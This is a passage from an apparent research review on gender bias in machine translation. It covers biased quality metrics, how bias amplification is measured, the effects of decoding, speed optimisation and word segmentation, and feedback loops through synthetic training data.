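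The comparison also mixed the effect of the metric with the effect of sampling, because the 50 candidates came from random sampling instead of greedy decoding. Picking one of the 50 at random would have separated the two effects.

### Can a metric correct its own bias?

Jang and colleagues designed FairQE to correct existing metrics. A language model looks for words that could affect gender and writes versions of the translation in other genders. The original metric scores all these versions, and the language model gives a separate score that is meant to ignore irrelevant gender differences.

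The final score is a weighted average of the original metric's score and the language model's score. The weight on the language model is

w = B / (1 + B)

where B measures how biased the original metric appears to be on that sentence. For ambiguous input, B is five times the difference between the highest and lowest scores for the different versions. If they differ by 0.02, B is 0.1 and the language model gets 9% of the weight. If they differ by 0.1, it gets 33%. For clear input, B instead depends on how much higher the metric scores a version with the wrong gender.

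With CometKiwi 22 as the original metric, FairQE reduced the average shortfall in feminine scores on ambiguous input from 1.5% to 0.6% across six languages. In French, the shortfall was still 1.4%. Gender-neutral translations continued to score lower than gendered ones in all three languages tested.

On clear input, FairQE gave the correct version a higher score more often. Its accuracy rose from 55.3% to 74.0% in Hindi, from 95.0% to 97.3% in Arabic and from 99.2% to 99.7% in German. These figures combine masculine and feminine input, so they do not show whether the gap between the two shrank.

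FairQE's scores also matched human ratings of English-German translations more closely than CometKiwi 22's did, with average agreement of 0.812 compared with 0.743. But the same language model reached 0.830 when the researchers used it with an existing rating method, so the improvement may have come from adding a language model rather than from correcting gender bias. Mistakes in finding gendered words can also affect the final score. Jang and colleagues did not test whether using FairQE improves filtering or changes which system developers choose.

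Other researchers are building tests for the same problem. Jang and colleagues cite GAMBIT+, a 2025 challenge set for gender bias in quality estimation. WMT, the conference that runs the competition Kocmi and colleagues studied, again invited researchers to submit challenge sets for 2026. It sends these sets to every team that enters a metric, so researchers can use them to test new metrics for gender bias, but developers don't have to fix any bias the tests reveal.

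### What developers could do

The most direct remedy is to report scores separately for masculine and feminine input. In the example at the start of this section, developers would see that system B gains 12 points for women and loses 4 for men. They would still need a rule for choosing between the systems. If they judged each system by its score on the gender it translates less well, they would choose B whatever the gender balance of the test set.

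Separate scores for each gender are reliable only with enough examples of each. English FLORES contains about 28 feminine words from Muller and colleagues' list. If we treat these as 28 test sentences, the standard error of a difference between accuracies of 60% and 72% would be about 13 percentage points, larger than the 12-point difference. With 300 sentences, it would be about 4 points.

Counterfactual pairs give both genders equal weight and prevent differences in topic from making one gender's sentences harder. However, developers who repeatedly use one small test set to choose systems may end up with systems that do well only on that set. Stanovsky and colleagues warned that WinoMT "would probably be easy to overfit" and called for more natural sentences. A biased quality estimation metric could also distort the comparison, so it is safer to check the gendered words directly. Bentivogli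 and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy on those words alongside BLEU because it shows differences between systems more clearly.

A balanced validation set prevents the larger group from dominating the choice of checkpoint. In their 2022 experiments, Savoldi and colleagues used the balanced set from Gaido and colleagues, yet most of their systems were still far more accurate on masculine words. Validation loss covers every word in a translation, so the few words that mark gender have little influence on it, even when half the speakers are women. Developers would probably do better to also track feminine and masculine accuracy during training.

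Developers can check whether a test set is unbalanced by counting masculine and feminine words, for example with the Gender-GAP pipeline. To tell whether the imbalance changed the ranking of two systems, they also need separate scores for each gender.

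## Do translation systems exaggerate the imbalance in their training data?

A translation system can use masculine forms more often than the translations it learned from do, an effect called amplification. The most direct cause is that systems commonly return only the most probable translation. Methods for speeding up a system and for splitting words can also widen the gender gap, even when the training data stay the same. The amount of amplification in translation is mostly unknown because few studies compare a system's output with similar sentences from its training data.

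### Measuring amplification

The best-known measure comes from image recognition. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to label the activity in a photograph and the gender of the person doing it. For each activity, they calculated the share of men:

b = men / (men + women)

For each activity, amplification is the majority gender's share in the model's output minus its share in the training data. Women were 67% of the people cooking in the training photographs, but the model labelled 84% of cooks in new photographs as women, an amplification of 17 percentage points. The average over all activities was 5 points, although fewer than half of them showed any amplification.

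This calculation doesn't use the correct labels for the new photographs. It works only if the new photographs have the same mix of people and activities as the training set.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021) found other problems with the measure in *Directional Bias Amplification*. It links an activity or object to men whenever more than half of the people pictured with it are men, even if men are a majority of the whole dataset. In one image collection, men were 71% of all the people but only 56% of those pictured with an oven, so ovens were associated with women relative to the rest of the collection. The model exaggerated this association, and men's share of its oven images fell by 10 points. The original measure counted that as a reduction in bias.

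The original measure also can't show whether a model guesses the gender from the object or the object from the gender. Wang and Russakovsky's replacement separates the two. For guesses about gender, it uses the difference

Δ = P(predicted gender | actual object) − P(actual gender | actual object)

The difference counts as amplification if it strengthens an association in the training data. A gender and an object are associated if they occur together more often than they would by chance. In translation, the source normally states the occupation and the system has to choose a gender, so the relevant direction is from occupation to gender. A system that always chooses the correct gender has no amplification by this measure, however unbalanced its training data.

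Much of the amplification that Zhao and colleagues measured in the same image collection came from the cut-off for turning scores into labels. Their model labelled 75.6% of people as men, although only 71.2% were. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off so that the two shares matched, without retraining the model or changing its data, amplification on the original measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

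Ambiguous input is harder to assess because it has no correct gender. Wang and Russakovsky illustrated this with a language model that filled in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations. Its amplification was 0.137 compared with an even split between "he" and "she", 0.037 compared with Wikipedia, and −0.125 compared with American employment statistics. The model's output was the same in all three comparisons, so anyone claiming amplification has to specify the baseline.

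Zhao and colleagues' formula also leaves out any activity with exactly equal numbers of men and women. *DPA* (2024), a paper on amplification measures, describes difficulty with balanced data as a general weakness of measures that count how often two labels occur together.

### Comparing like with like

Even when the training data is the baseline, a careless comparison can make a model appear to amplify an imbalance. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) studied the image generator Stable Diffusion, using written prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" for 62 occupations. On average, the gender split in the generated images was 12.6 percentage points further from even than the split in training images whose captions named the occupation.

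The prompts never gave the person's gender, but more than half of the captions did. Captions mentioned gender especially often when it went against a stereotype. They mentioned it for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. The images whose captions left gender out, as the prompts did, were therefore more skewed than the full set. The table shows how the result changed as Seshadri and colleagues made the comparison fairer.

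| Training images used for comparison | Apparent amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All images whose captions name the occupation | 12.6 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.7 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.8 |
| Only captions that meet both conditions | 4.4 |
| All captions, with the same captions as prompts | 0.7 |

Using the captions as prompts removes the difference in wording entirely, but many captions include the person's gender. In this last test, amplification was 2.1 points for captions without gender words. Most of the original 12.6 points had come from comparing captions with prompts that were worded differently.

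The same mistake is easy to make in translation. When a system translates "The mechanic is here" into German, the right baseline is how the training data translates "mechanic" when the English doesn't state the person's gender. Iluz and colleagues counted almost ten masculine German occupation names for every feminine one, but their count also includes sentences that state the person's gender, so it can't serve as the baseline for ambiguous sentences.

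When the input makes a person's gender clear, the comparable training sentences are those with a similar cue. Translations of sentences like "My sister is a mechanic" should almost always be feminine, however few such sentences the corpus has. A system that often uses masculine forms for these women is therefore more skewed than the comparable data, unless the training translations already contain the same errors because of label bias.

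Murillo and colleagues compared translations with employment figures instead, and found that systems translated Basque housekeepers as masculine far more often than those figures would predict. The output therefore doesn't match the workforce, but the training data may not match it either.

### Why the likelier form wins every time

A translation system that always picks the likelier form can exaggerate an imbalance in its training data. If 70% of the training translations of "the doctor" are masculine when nothing reveals the doctor's gender, such a system will use the masculine form every time in these cases. If it instead uses sampling, which picks the output at random according to the model's probabilities, it will use the masculine form only about 70% of the time.

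The table extends this to three invented occupations that are equally common in the data.

| Occupation | Masculine in training | Masculine with sampling | Masculine when the likelier form always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Teacher | 55% | 55% | 100% |
| Nurse | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| All three | 52% | 52% | 67% |

The overall masculine share rises by only 15 points, but the average amplification per occupation is 35 points. The total is smaller because the change for nurses is in the opposite direction and partly cancels the changes for doctors and teachers. A study that counts only the total number of masculine and feminine words could miss a large increase in stereotyping.

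The teachers show the most amplification even though their data are the most balanced. If balancing a corpus reduced the masculine share for doctors from 90% to 60%, the output would still be 100% masculine, so the measured amplification would rise from 10 to 40 points. The output would change only once the feminine form became more likely than the masculine, and it would then become entirely feminine.

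Real systems are less extreme because other words in a sentence also affect the probabilities. A feminine translation of "the doctor" may be slightly more likely in a sentence about childbirth than in one about football. Systems then use the feminine form in sentences where its probability is above half.

The same mechanism can cause errors when the source states the person's gender. In the earlier example with a 7:1 masculine prior and a 5:1 feminine cue, sampling would produce the feminine form 42% of the time. Always choosing the more likely form would never produce it, but would raise accuracy for a man with an equally strong cue from 97% to 100%.

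This may also help explain why Stable Diffusion amplified the imbalance so little in the fairest comparison. It starts each image from different random noise, so it can produce both men and women from the same prompt, much as sampling would. Most translation systems don't work this way, so the result for images is weak evidence that they would reproduce their training data as faithfully.

### Beam search and sampling

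Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, compared sampling with beam search for German-to-English translation. Sampling gives much worse translations, so they stopped training the beam-search model early to compare the two at equal BLEU.

| | Sampling | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Complete | One third of a pass through the data |
| BLEU | 16.2 | 16.2 |
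| Recall of "she" | 35% | 4% |
| Recall of "her" | 33% | 2% |

Beam search had higher recall than sampling for masculine pronouns, meaning it reproduced a larger share of the masculine pronouns in the human translations. It also replaced "she" and "her" with masculine pronouns more often than sampling did, and it never replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of beam search, because the two models had very different amounts of training. Savoldi and colleagues later found that speech translation systems learn masculine forms early and feminine forms mostly later in training. A model that has seen only a third of its data may therefore do badly on "she" whatever the decoding method. With full training, beam search scored about 14 BLEU points more than sampling, and a fully trained model using beam search might recognise far more women.

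Another experiment by Roberts and colleagues avoids this problem by using fully trained models and varying only the decoding. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At 1, the system samples words according to the model's probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most probable next word. Roberts and colleagues compared the share of feminine pronouns in the output with the share in human translations.

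In translation from German and French into English, lower temperatures and beam search shifted the output towards masculine pronouns, which were more common in the training data. In translation from English into German, they shifted it towards "sie" ("she"), which is more common in the training data than "er" ("he") because it also means "they" and, with a capital letter, the polite "you".

The German result is good evidence that the effect depends on how common a word is, not on something peculiar to masculine words. Beam search was also worse than sampling at producing rare words in general. The German result is not evidence that beam search helps women, though, because many of the extra uses of "sie" may refer to groups or to the person addressed.

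This experiment comes closest to answering Seshadri and colleagues' objection, because it compares human and machine translations from the same test collections and varies the decoding within one trained model. It still doesn't directly count how comparable sentences are translated in the training data. The models are also from 2020 and use a convolutional design that developers have since largely replaced with Transformers.

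Sampling is not a practical remedy if it lowers BLEU by 14 points. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021), in *First the Worst*, instead looked for better translations among the candidates that beam search had already found. They kept those in which the person's occupation had the right gender and chose the most probable. The table shows accuracy on WinoMT.

| Method | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
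| Most probable of 4 candidates | 60.1% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Most probable of 20 candidates | 59.0% | 46.4% | 46.8% |
| Choice by gender among 20 candidates | 74.3% | 63.5% | 59.3% |
| Choice by gender among 20 gender variants | 84.2% | 66.3% | 65.3% |

For the last row, they took the most probable translation and had the model score versions of it with different gender endings, so that the candidates differed in gender rather than in unimportant details of wording.

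The models could evidently produce many correct translations but ranked them too low. Searching more widely without changing how the final translation was chosen didn't help, and Delta G rose by 1 to 2 points in each language. We would expect this if the most probable translation is often masculine and a wider search finds it more reliably.

These gains don't measure amplification directly, because the selection used the correct gender from WinoMT's labels. When Saunders and colleagues instead used a separate program to work out whom the pronoun referred to, accuracy was only 1 to 4 points lower, but that program still gave the system extra help in using the cue. The benefit also depends on how the system chooses a translation, since using a biased quality metric can make the output slightly more masculine.

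### Making systems faster

Companies that translate large amounts of text often simplify their models to save time. In *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation*, Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues (2021) tested how this affects the translation of gender. They considered WinoMT too ambiguous, so they built SimpleGEN, a set of short sentences such as "My sister is a physician" and "That physician is a funny lady!" Four commercial systems translated the second sentence into Spanish with a masculine word for the physician, although "lady" shows that the physician is a woman.

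SimpleGEN pairs men and women with occupations associated with either gender. A program looks up each translated occupation in a dictionary and marks its gender as correct, incorrect or inconclusive.

Renduchintala and colleagues applied four changes to Transformer models:

- They used greedy search, which keeps only one candidate translation instead of five.
- They replaced part of the decoder's attention with a simple average over the words produced so far.
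- They cut the decoder from six layers to two.
- They stored the model's numbers with only 8 bits each, a step called quantization.

Together, the changes cut decoding time by about 80%. The table compares the original models with the fastest ones, using averages from three training runs.

| | German, original | German, fastest | Spanish, original | Spanish, fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 27.2 | 24.7 | 33.2 | 31.1 |
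| Men in male-typed jobs | 74.2% | 70.3% | 88.2% | 82.3% |
| Women in female-typed jobs | 57.5% | 46.3% | 69.4% | 58.7% |
| Men in female-typed jobs | 52.3% | 36.7% | 48.1% | 43.4% |
| Women in male-typed jobs | 31.6% | 14.8% | 41.7% | 29.5% |

The faster German model became more stereotyped for both genders. Its accuracy fell by 16.8 percentage points for women in male-typed jobs and by 15.6 for men in female-typed jobs. Relative to the original values, accuracy for these women fell by 53.2% and BLEU by 9.2%, but these percentages exaggerate the contrast because the women started from a low base and BLEU and accuracy have different scales. In Spanish, women lost 12.2 percentage points in male-typed jobs and 10.7 in female-typed ones, compared with 4.7 to 5.9 for men.

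A badly simplified model can get the occupation noun itself wrong, so that the program finds no usable occupation word in the translation. Some of the lost accuracy may come from such errors, which would not be a shift towards the masculine.

Greedy search alone did little harm. Accuracy for women in male-typed jobs fell from 31.6% to 29.7% in German and rose from 41.7% to 42.8% in Spanish. The largest loss was 6 points, for women in female-typed jobs in German. This doesn't conflict with Roberts and colleagues' findings, because greedy search and beam search both look for the most probable translation, and replacing one with the other doesn't remove the main cause of amplification.

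The simplified attention did more damage. On its own, it lowered accuracy for women in male-typed jobs from 31.6% to 23.9%. German BLEU fell by only 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only BLEU would see almost no change.

Because all models for a language were trained on the same data and translated the same test sentences, the experiment is strong evidence that design choices can widen a gender gap. However, Renduchintala and colleagues use "amplification" to mean an increase in bias relative to the original model. They did not measure the skew of the training data, so their figures don't show how much the original model had already exaggerated it.

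### Splitting words

Design choices matter even when speed is not the goal. In a 2021 study of speech translation, Gaido and colleagues trained five systems for each target language on the same TED talks, varying only how each system split words in the translation.

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) merges letters that often occur together. Dynamic programming encoding (DPE) uses a trained model to choose among possible splits. Morfessor and LMVR are designed to split words into meaningful parts, such as stems and endings. The fifth system builds every word from single characters. The table shows accuracy when speakers refer to themselves, where only the voice reveals the gender. It also shows BLEU averaged over two test sets.

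| Method | French: women | French: men | French: BLEU | Italian: women | Italian: men | Italian: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 37.2% | 75.4% | 28.3 | 33.2% | 88.5% | 21.6 |
| Characters | 48.2% | 74.8% | 26.9 | 48.3% | 85.1% | 21.0 |
| DPE | 49.1% | 70.3% | 27.6 | 44.8% | 81.6% | 21.8 |
| Morfessor | 42.7% | 75.1% | 27.7 | 36.6% | 81.0% | 21.6 |
| LMVR | 32.9% | 77.0% | 28.2 | 39.6% | 89.0% | 21.8 |

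Splitting text into characters instead of BPE subwords raised accuracy for women by 11 points in French and 15 in Italian, and lowered accuracy for men by less than 4 points, even though the training data were equally unbalanced in every case.

Gaido and colleagues found that neither the variety of words a system used nor the number of extra pieces that feminine words were split into consistently predicted its gender accuracy. In French, DPE added the most pieces to feminine forms but was still the most accurate for women. This fits the results of Iluz and colleagues, who later found that extra pieces had no clear effect once they accounted for word frequency.

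A more promising explanation is that some segmentation methods make the gender ending a separate piece and others don't. BPE split the French for "adopted" into "adop-té" in the masculine and "adop-tée" in the feminine, so the model had to learn "té" and "tée" as unrelated units. DPE produced "adop-t-é" and "adop-t-é-e", in which the final "e" marks the feminine. A model can learn that ending from common words and apply it to rare ones. Gaido and colleagues describe this idea as an intuition, based on a manual check of 50 sentences per system.

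They also trained a model with one encoder and two decoders, one using BPE and the other characters. Only the BPE decoder produced the final translations. In Italian, its accuracy for women rose from 33.2% to 52.2%, and BLEU rose from 21.6 to 22.3. In French, accuracy for women rose only from 37.2% to 40.6%. The character decoder could have helped only through the shared encoder, perhaps by causing it to keep more information about the speaker.

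Whether these systems amplify the skew in their data depends on the baseline. If the test contained equal numbers of words for women and men, the French BPE system would have made about 69% of them masculine. About 70% of the speakers in the training data are men, so the system does not amplify the skew by this simple comparison. But half of the test speakers are women, and in the comparable training examples, where women talk about themselves, the reference translations are normally feminine. Compared with those examples, the system uses masculine forms far too often.

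### Large language models

For large language models, there is usually no baseline for measuring exaggeration, because developers disclose little about the training data. When Manna and colleagues removed the gender cues from WinoMT sentences, Llama 2 translated 85% of the people as masculine and TowerInstruct translated 75% as masculine.

Stereotypes about jobs can't fully explain these figures. WinoMT has about as many people in jobs associated with women as in jobs associated with men, so a system that followed only the stereotypes would use masculine forms for about half of them.

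However, the figures don't establish amplification. If 85% of comparable people in Llama 2's training data were masculine, the model would be reproducing the imbalance in its data, but if only 60% were, it would be exaggerating that imbalance considerably.

The masculine prior weakened with instruction tuning. TowerBase, the version of TowerInstruct without that tuning, had almost the same prior as Llama 2. Between Llama 2 and TowerInstruct, accuracy rose from 10% to 41% for women in jobs associated with men, and fell from 70% to 58% for men in jobs associated with women.

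TowerInstruct also became less dependent on the type of job. Jobs associated with women made up 73% of the sentence pairs that Llama 2 translated correctly for both "he" and "she", compared with 50% for TowerInstruct. But TowerInstruct translated both sentences in a pair correctly no more often than mBART, an older encoder-decoder model (36.7% against 38.5%).

Instruction tuning adds new examples and also changes how the model responds, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from that of the method. Manna and colleagues say it is unclear which part of the process caused the improvement.

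Comparing a model's writing with people's is another way to look for amplification. In *Man Made Language Models?*, Doyen and Todirascu (2026) did this for French masculine generics, which are masculine words used for mixed groups or people of unknown gender, such as "les étudiants" for students in general. They gave everyday questions and instructions to six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, and compared the answers with two sets of human answers, from the Open Assistant project and French Wikipedia users.

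When the prompt had no masculine generic, the models used one in about 28% of their answers. All six models did so more often than the Open Assistant writers, but many did so about as often as the Wikipedia users or less often. When Doyen and Todirascu counted only answers that mentioned people, the rates were about 69% to 76% for both models and humans, with no significant differences.

The order reverses when masculine generics are counted as a share of all nouns for people. They made up 54% to 59% of these nouns in the models' answers, 61% in the Wikipedia answers and 65% in the Open Assistant ones. The Open Assistant writers mentioned people in fewer answers, but used the masculine more often when they did.

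These results give no clear sign that the models exaggerate the human habit. The wording of the prompt made a much larger difference. When the prompt contained a masculine generic, the share of answers with one rose from 28% to 79%.

But the comparison doesn't answer Seshadri and colleagues' objection. Of the 10,000 prompts without masculine generics, only 677 came from the two human datasets, so the people and the models were mostly answering different questions. The human answers are also not the models' training data, and none of the tasks tested translation itself. A direct test for translation would count how often the training translations use each gender for people whose gender is unstated, then have the trained system translate new sentences of the same kind.

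## Can biased translations make later training data more unbalanced?

A translation system that overuses masculine forms could pass this bias on to later systems if people publish its translations, or developers save them as synthetic training data (text that a model wrote), and later systems learn from them. There is some evidence for each step. However, the experiments that track a skew over several generations of models used images or English text, not translations.

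### A three-round example

Suppose human translators use masculine forms for 70% of doctors whose gender the source does not reveal, and every system uses masculine forms 5 percentage points more often than its training data. The first system learns only from human translations, so it uses masculine forms for 75% of these doctors. Developers then train each later system on a new mixture of human translations and the previous system's output.

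If half of the mixture is synthetic, the second system's training data are 72.5% masculine, halfway between 70% and 75%, and its output is 77.5% masculine. The table shows the masculine share of the output for different mixtures.

| Synthetic share of training data | First system | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
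| 50% | 75.0% | 77.5% | 78.8% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| 80% | 75.0% | 79.0% | 82.2% | 84.8% | 95.0% |
| 100% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 100.0% |

As long as each mixture includes new human translations, the increases get smaller and the skew settles. The masculine share of the output approaches

h + a / (1 − s)

where h is the masculine share in human translations, a is the skew that each system adds, and s is the synthetic share of the training data.

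Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a similar limit for datasets that keep their old examples. In each round, people add m new examples and the latest model labels k more. If each model's skew stays within δ of its training data's skew, the total amplification is at most δ(m + k)/m. With equal numbers of human and model examples, the limit is 2δ, which matches the 10 points in the second row of the table.

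If developers stop adding human translations, the skew keeps growing until every doctor is translated as masculine. It also grows if the share of machine translations in the training data rises from one round to the next, because that raises the level at which the skew settles.

The same arithmetic applies when the doctor in the source text is explicitly a woman. If human translators never got her gender wrong and each system added 5 percentage points to the error rate, training on a half-synthetic mixture would eventually raise it from 5% to 10%.

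Real systems may not add the same skew in every round. A system that always picked the more common form would translate every doctor as masculine from the start, so further rounds could not make its output more skewed. But they could make the default harder to change. If 20% of the data came from the old system, the new one would switch to feminine forms only when human translators used the masculine for fewer than 37.5% of these doctors, rather than fewer than 50%. If half the data did, the masculine would never become the less common form, even if the translators always used the feminine.

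### Do machine translations contain fewer feminine forms?

In *Machine Translationese*, Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021) tested this part of the loop in translation itself. They trained three kinds of system on about 1.5 million sentence pairs from Europarl, then had each system translate the English side of its own training data. Each system's translations can therefore be compared directly with the human translations it learned from. As an example, they counted the French words for "president".

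| Translations | "président" | "présidente" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 93,774 | 1,490 | 63 : 1 |
| Phrase-based statistical system | 99,367 | 496 | 200 : 1 |
| LSTM, an older neural design | 95,272 | 291 | 327 : 1 |
| Transformer | 92,946 | 617 | 151 : 1 |

Even the Transformer, the best of the three, lost 59% of the feminine forms. These counts don't show what replaced them. The Transformer also used "président" slightly less often than the human translators, so some of the feminine forms may have been replaced by other words or left out. The counts also combine sentences that state the president's gender with sentences that don't.

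"President" may be an unusually bad case. Vanmassenhove and colleagues also calculated how evenly each system used the different forms of a word, averaged over all French words with at least two forms. Higher scores mean more variety. The human translations scored 75.2 and the Transformer's scored 73.1, so the loss was much smaller than for "president".

### How much machine output gets into training data?

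The share of web text that is machine translated is hard to measure because pages rarely label it. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) looked for indirect evidence in web pages collected between 2017 and 2020. They grouped 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages with their translations, and found that 57.1% belonged to groups covering three or more languages.

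That figure is a share of the sentences with a known translation, not of the whole web. Thompson and colleagues infer that machines produced most of the translations in the largest groups, because translation quality fell as the number of languages in a group rose. Sentence pairs from two-language groups averaged 74.5 on an automatic quality scale, compared with 68.3 for pairs from groups of eight or more languages.

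The problem appears to be worst in languages with little text online, where most translated sentences belonged to these larger groups. In French, only 17.5% of sentences had a known translation. That figure includes originals and human translations, so machine translations would have been a smaller share of the French text, unless the matching program missed many of them.

Methods for collecting sentence pairs can increase the share of machine translations in training data. The program that matched sentences across languages gave machine translations similarity scores about 2.8% higher on average than human ones. Developers who keep the highest-scoring pairs may therefore favour machine output. They can also filter some of it out, for example by removing pages made with common translation plug-ins. Google researchers began watermarking their system's translations to avoid training on them,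 according to Taori and Hashimoto.

More recently, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable web pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, and it was higher in English than in other languages. The study did not count machine translations separately. Its figures suggest that the synthetic share of web text is still rising, but they do not show how much of that text could teach a translation system masculine forms.

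Developers also create synthetic translations on purpose. *DIETA* (2026), a paper on an Italian-English translation model, describes about 353 million synthetic sentence pairs. Roughly half pair an English original with machine-written Italian, which could teach the model another system's masculine defaults. The other half pair an Italian original with machine-written English. Those defaults have much less influence when a model learns to translate into Italian from these pairs, because the Italian comes from the original texts. The developers used greedy decoding throughout, which can exaggerate a skew.

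Google trained its TranslateGemma models partly on translations by its Gemini 2.5 Flash model. According to *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026), Gemini produced 128 candidate translations of each selected text by sampling, and the quality estimation metric MetricX helped choose the best. MetricX also supplied part of the reward in a later stage of training. Random sampling should preserve more feminine forms than greedy decoding, but a metric that scores masculine translations higher could remove them. Zaranis and colleagues found that an earlier version of MetricX did this scoring for most languages, although choosing among candidates with two other metrics changed the gender skew only slightly.

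Machine translations can also be used to train general language models. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) describes a corpus built for this purpose in ten languages. Any masculine defaults in the corpus would be part of the text a model learns those languages from.

### What happens over several generations?

Taori and Hashimoto tested their theory on the photographs of everyday activities in which Zhao and colleagues had found amplification. They selected activities for which 60% to 80% of the people were women, about 70% overall. The first model labelled 90% of the people as women. They then repeatedly added new photographs, some with human labels and some with the latest model's labels, and retrained the model. After 16 rounds, the model labelled 97% of the people as women when 80% of the new photographs had model labels, and 95% when half did.

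The labels became more male for activities with more men. If translation worked the same way, feedback would make translations of "mechanic" more masculine and translations of "nurse" more feminine.

Another of their experiments is closer to translation because it involved generating text. A small language model completed English sentences over 13 rounds, with 80% of the new examples coming from the model itself. With beam search, the average number of quotation marks per completion, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the theoretical limit. With a form of sampling, it rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. Many translation systems use beam search, so this result is a reason to expect more feedback in translation, but the experiment did not measure gender.

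In *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024), Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot trained sequences of image generators, each on the previous one's output. In one collection of celebrity photographs, the minority gender group eventually disappeared from the generated images. In another, the images deteriorated but the balance between groups did not worsen, so feedback does not always remove the smaller group. Mixing in real images slowed the deterioration considerably, as the formula for the three-round example predicts.

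In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model on English biographies, then had it write new ones and trained it on those, repeating this for five rounds. In some runs, the model continued from the opening of a human biography, so it wrote about half of the text. In others, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples. The researchers then tested how accurately the model identified people's occupations from real biographies. The score in the table is higher when the model's accuracy differs more between women and men.

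| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model throughout, continuing biographies | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Same model throughout, whole biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Restarted each round, continuing biographies | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Restarted each round, whole biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

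The gap grew in every case at first, but not steadily. In the second row it later fell almost to its starting level, probably because the model was getting worse in general. The model's accuracy at identifying occupations had fallen from 80% to 72%. The gap also changed by 3 to 5 points between some neighbouring rounds, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Training on human biographies alone had already raised the gap from 10.3 to 13.2 before the first round.

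### One round in translation

Choubey and colleagues ran a control experiment that amounts to one round of the loop in translation. They added random sentences that the baseline system had translated to the training data, without filtering them for gender. Delta R rose in three languages and fell in two, and the average stayed at about 32 points.

The synthetic share, calculated from the dataset sizes, was about 1% in French, 14% in German, 19% in Russian, 24% in Hebrew and 50% in Italian. Italian also had the largest increase in Delta R, at 5 points. This fits the idea that the synthetic share affects Delta R, but Delta R fell by a similar amount in German, so a single result of this size is weak evidence.

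Synthetic data can also narrow the gap if developers filter them for correct gender, as Choubey and colleagues did in their main experiment. They also tried the filter with back-translation, in which a machine translates target-language text into English. For German, filtered back-translation gave 87.7% accuracy on WinoMT, compared with 85.4% for the filtered translations from English and 75.5% for the baseline. Back-translation required 90 million raw sentences, instead of 26 million, to produce the same amount of filtered data.

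In the three-round example, a filter that kept equal numbers of masculine and feminine translations would reverse the feedback. If half of the data were synthetic, the mixture would be 60% masculine in every round and the output would be 65% masculine, compared with an eventual 80% without the filter. Whether synthetic data widen or narrow the gap therefore depends on how developers select them.

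### When poorly served users leave

A second loop works through users instead of published text. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) describes a system that learns from its own users. People who get poor results are more likely to leave, so their group supplies less data. The next version then fits the remaining users better and the shrinking group even worse.

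Training data that start out balanced can become unbalanced over time. Their simulated example begins with two groups of equal size and a classifier that performs equally well for both. Users are less likely to stay when the error rate for their group is higher. Because training minimises the average error, the classifier starts to perform better for one group and worse for the other, and after 500 rounds almost none of the data come from the second group.

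For this to happen in translation, several conditions would have to hold:

- The developer trains on text, recordings or corrections from users, not only on web pages and existing corpora.
- Women get worse translations and notice. Many people use a translation system because they can't read the target language, so they may never see that it has made them masculine.
- Women leave more often than men as a result, which is less likely if competing systems make the same mistakes.
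- Their departure removes examples that the system needs in order to handle feminine input.

The last condition is more plausible for speech than for text. When a woman stops using a speech translator, she no longer contributes recordings of her voice or first-person sentences. In written text, people also write about the other gender, so losing female users would not necessarily reduce the number of sentences about women.

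Dissatisfied users who keep using a system could have the opposite effect by correcting its translations. In Savoldi and colleagues' editing study, translators had to correct far more words in the feminine versions than in the masculine ones. If a developer trained on such corrections, the system would gain the most new feminine examples where its errors were worst.

### How to measure the loop

A direct test would start with a translation model trained only on human translations, for example from English into German. Researchers would use it to translate new English text, train the next model on a mix of these translations and new human ones, and continue for at least five generations. They would repeat the process with machine translations making up 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the mix, keeping the total amount of data the same. The 0% runs would show how much the results change for reasons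 other than machine-translated data, and repeating each mix several times would show how much they vary by chance.

In each generation, the researchers would use ambiguous input to measure the skew that each system adds to comparable training data. They would separately measure recall for women and men on input that states the person's gender. If the added skew stayed constant, the three-round formula would predict where each mixture settles.

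Researchers could compare beam search with sampling, and unfiltered translations with ones filtered for gender or by a quality metric. This would show which of the developers' choices drive the feedback. Models the size of Choubey and colleagues' would be large enough for a first test, since those models had measurable gender gaps.
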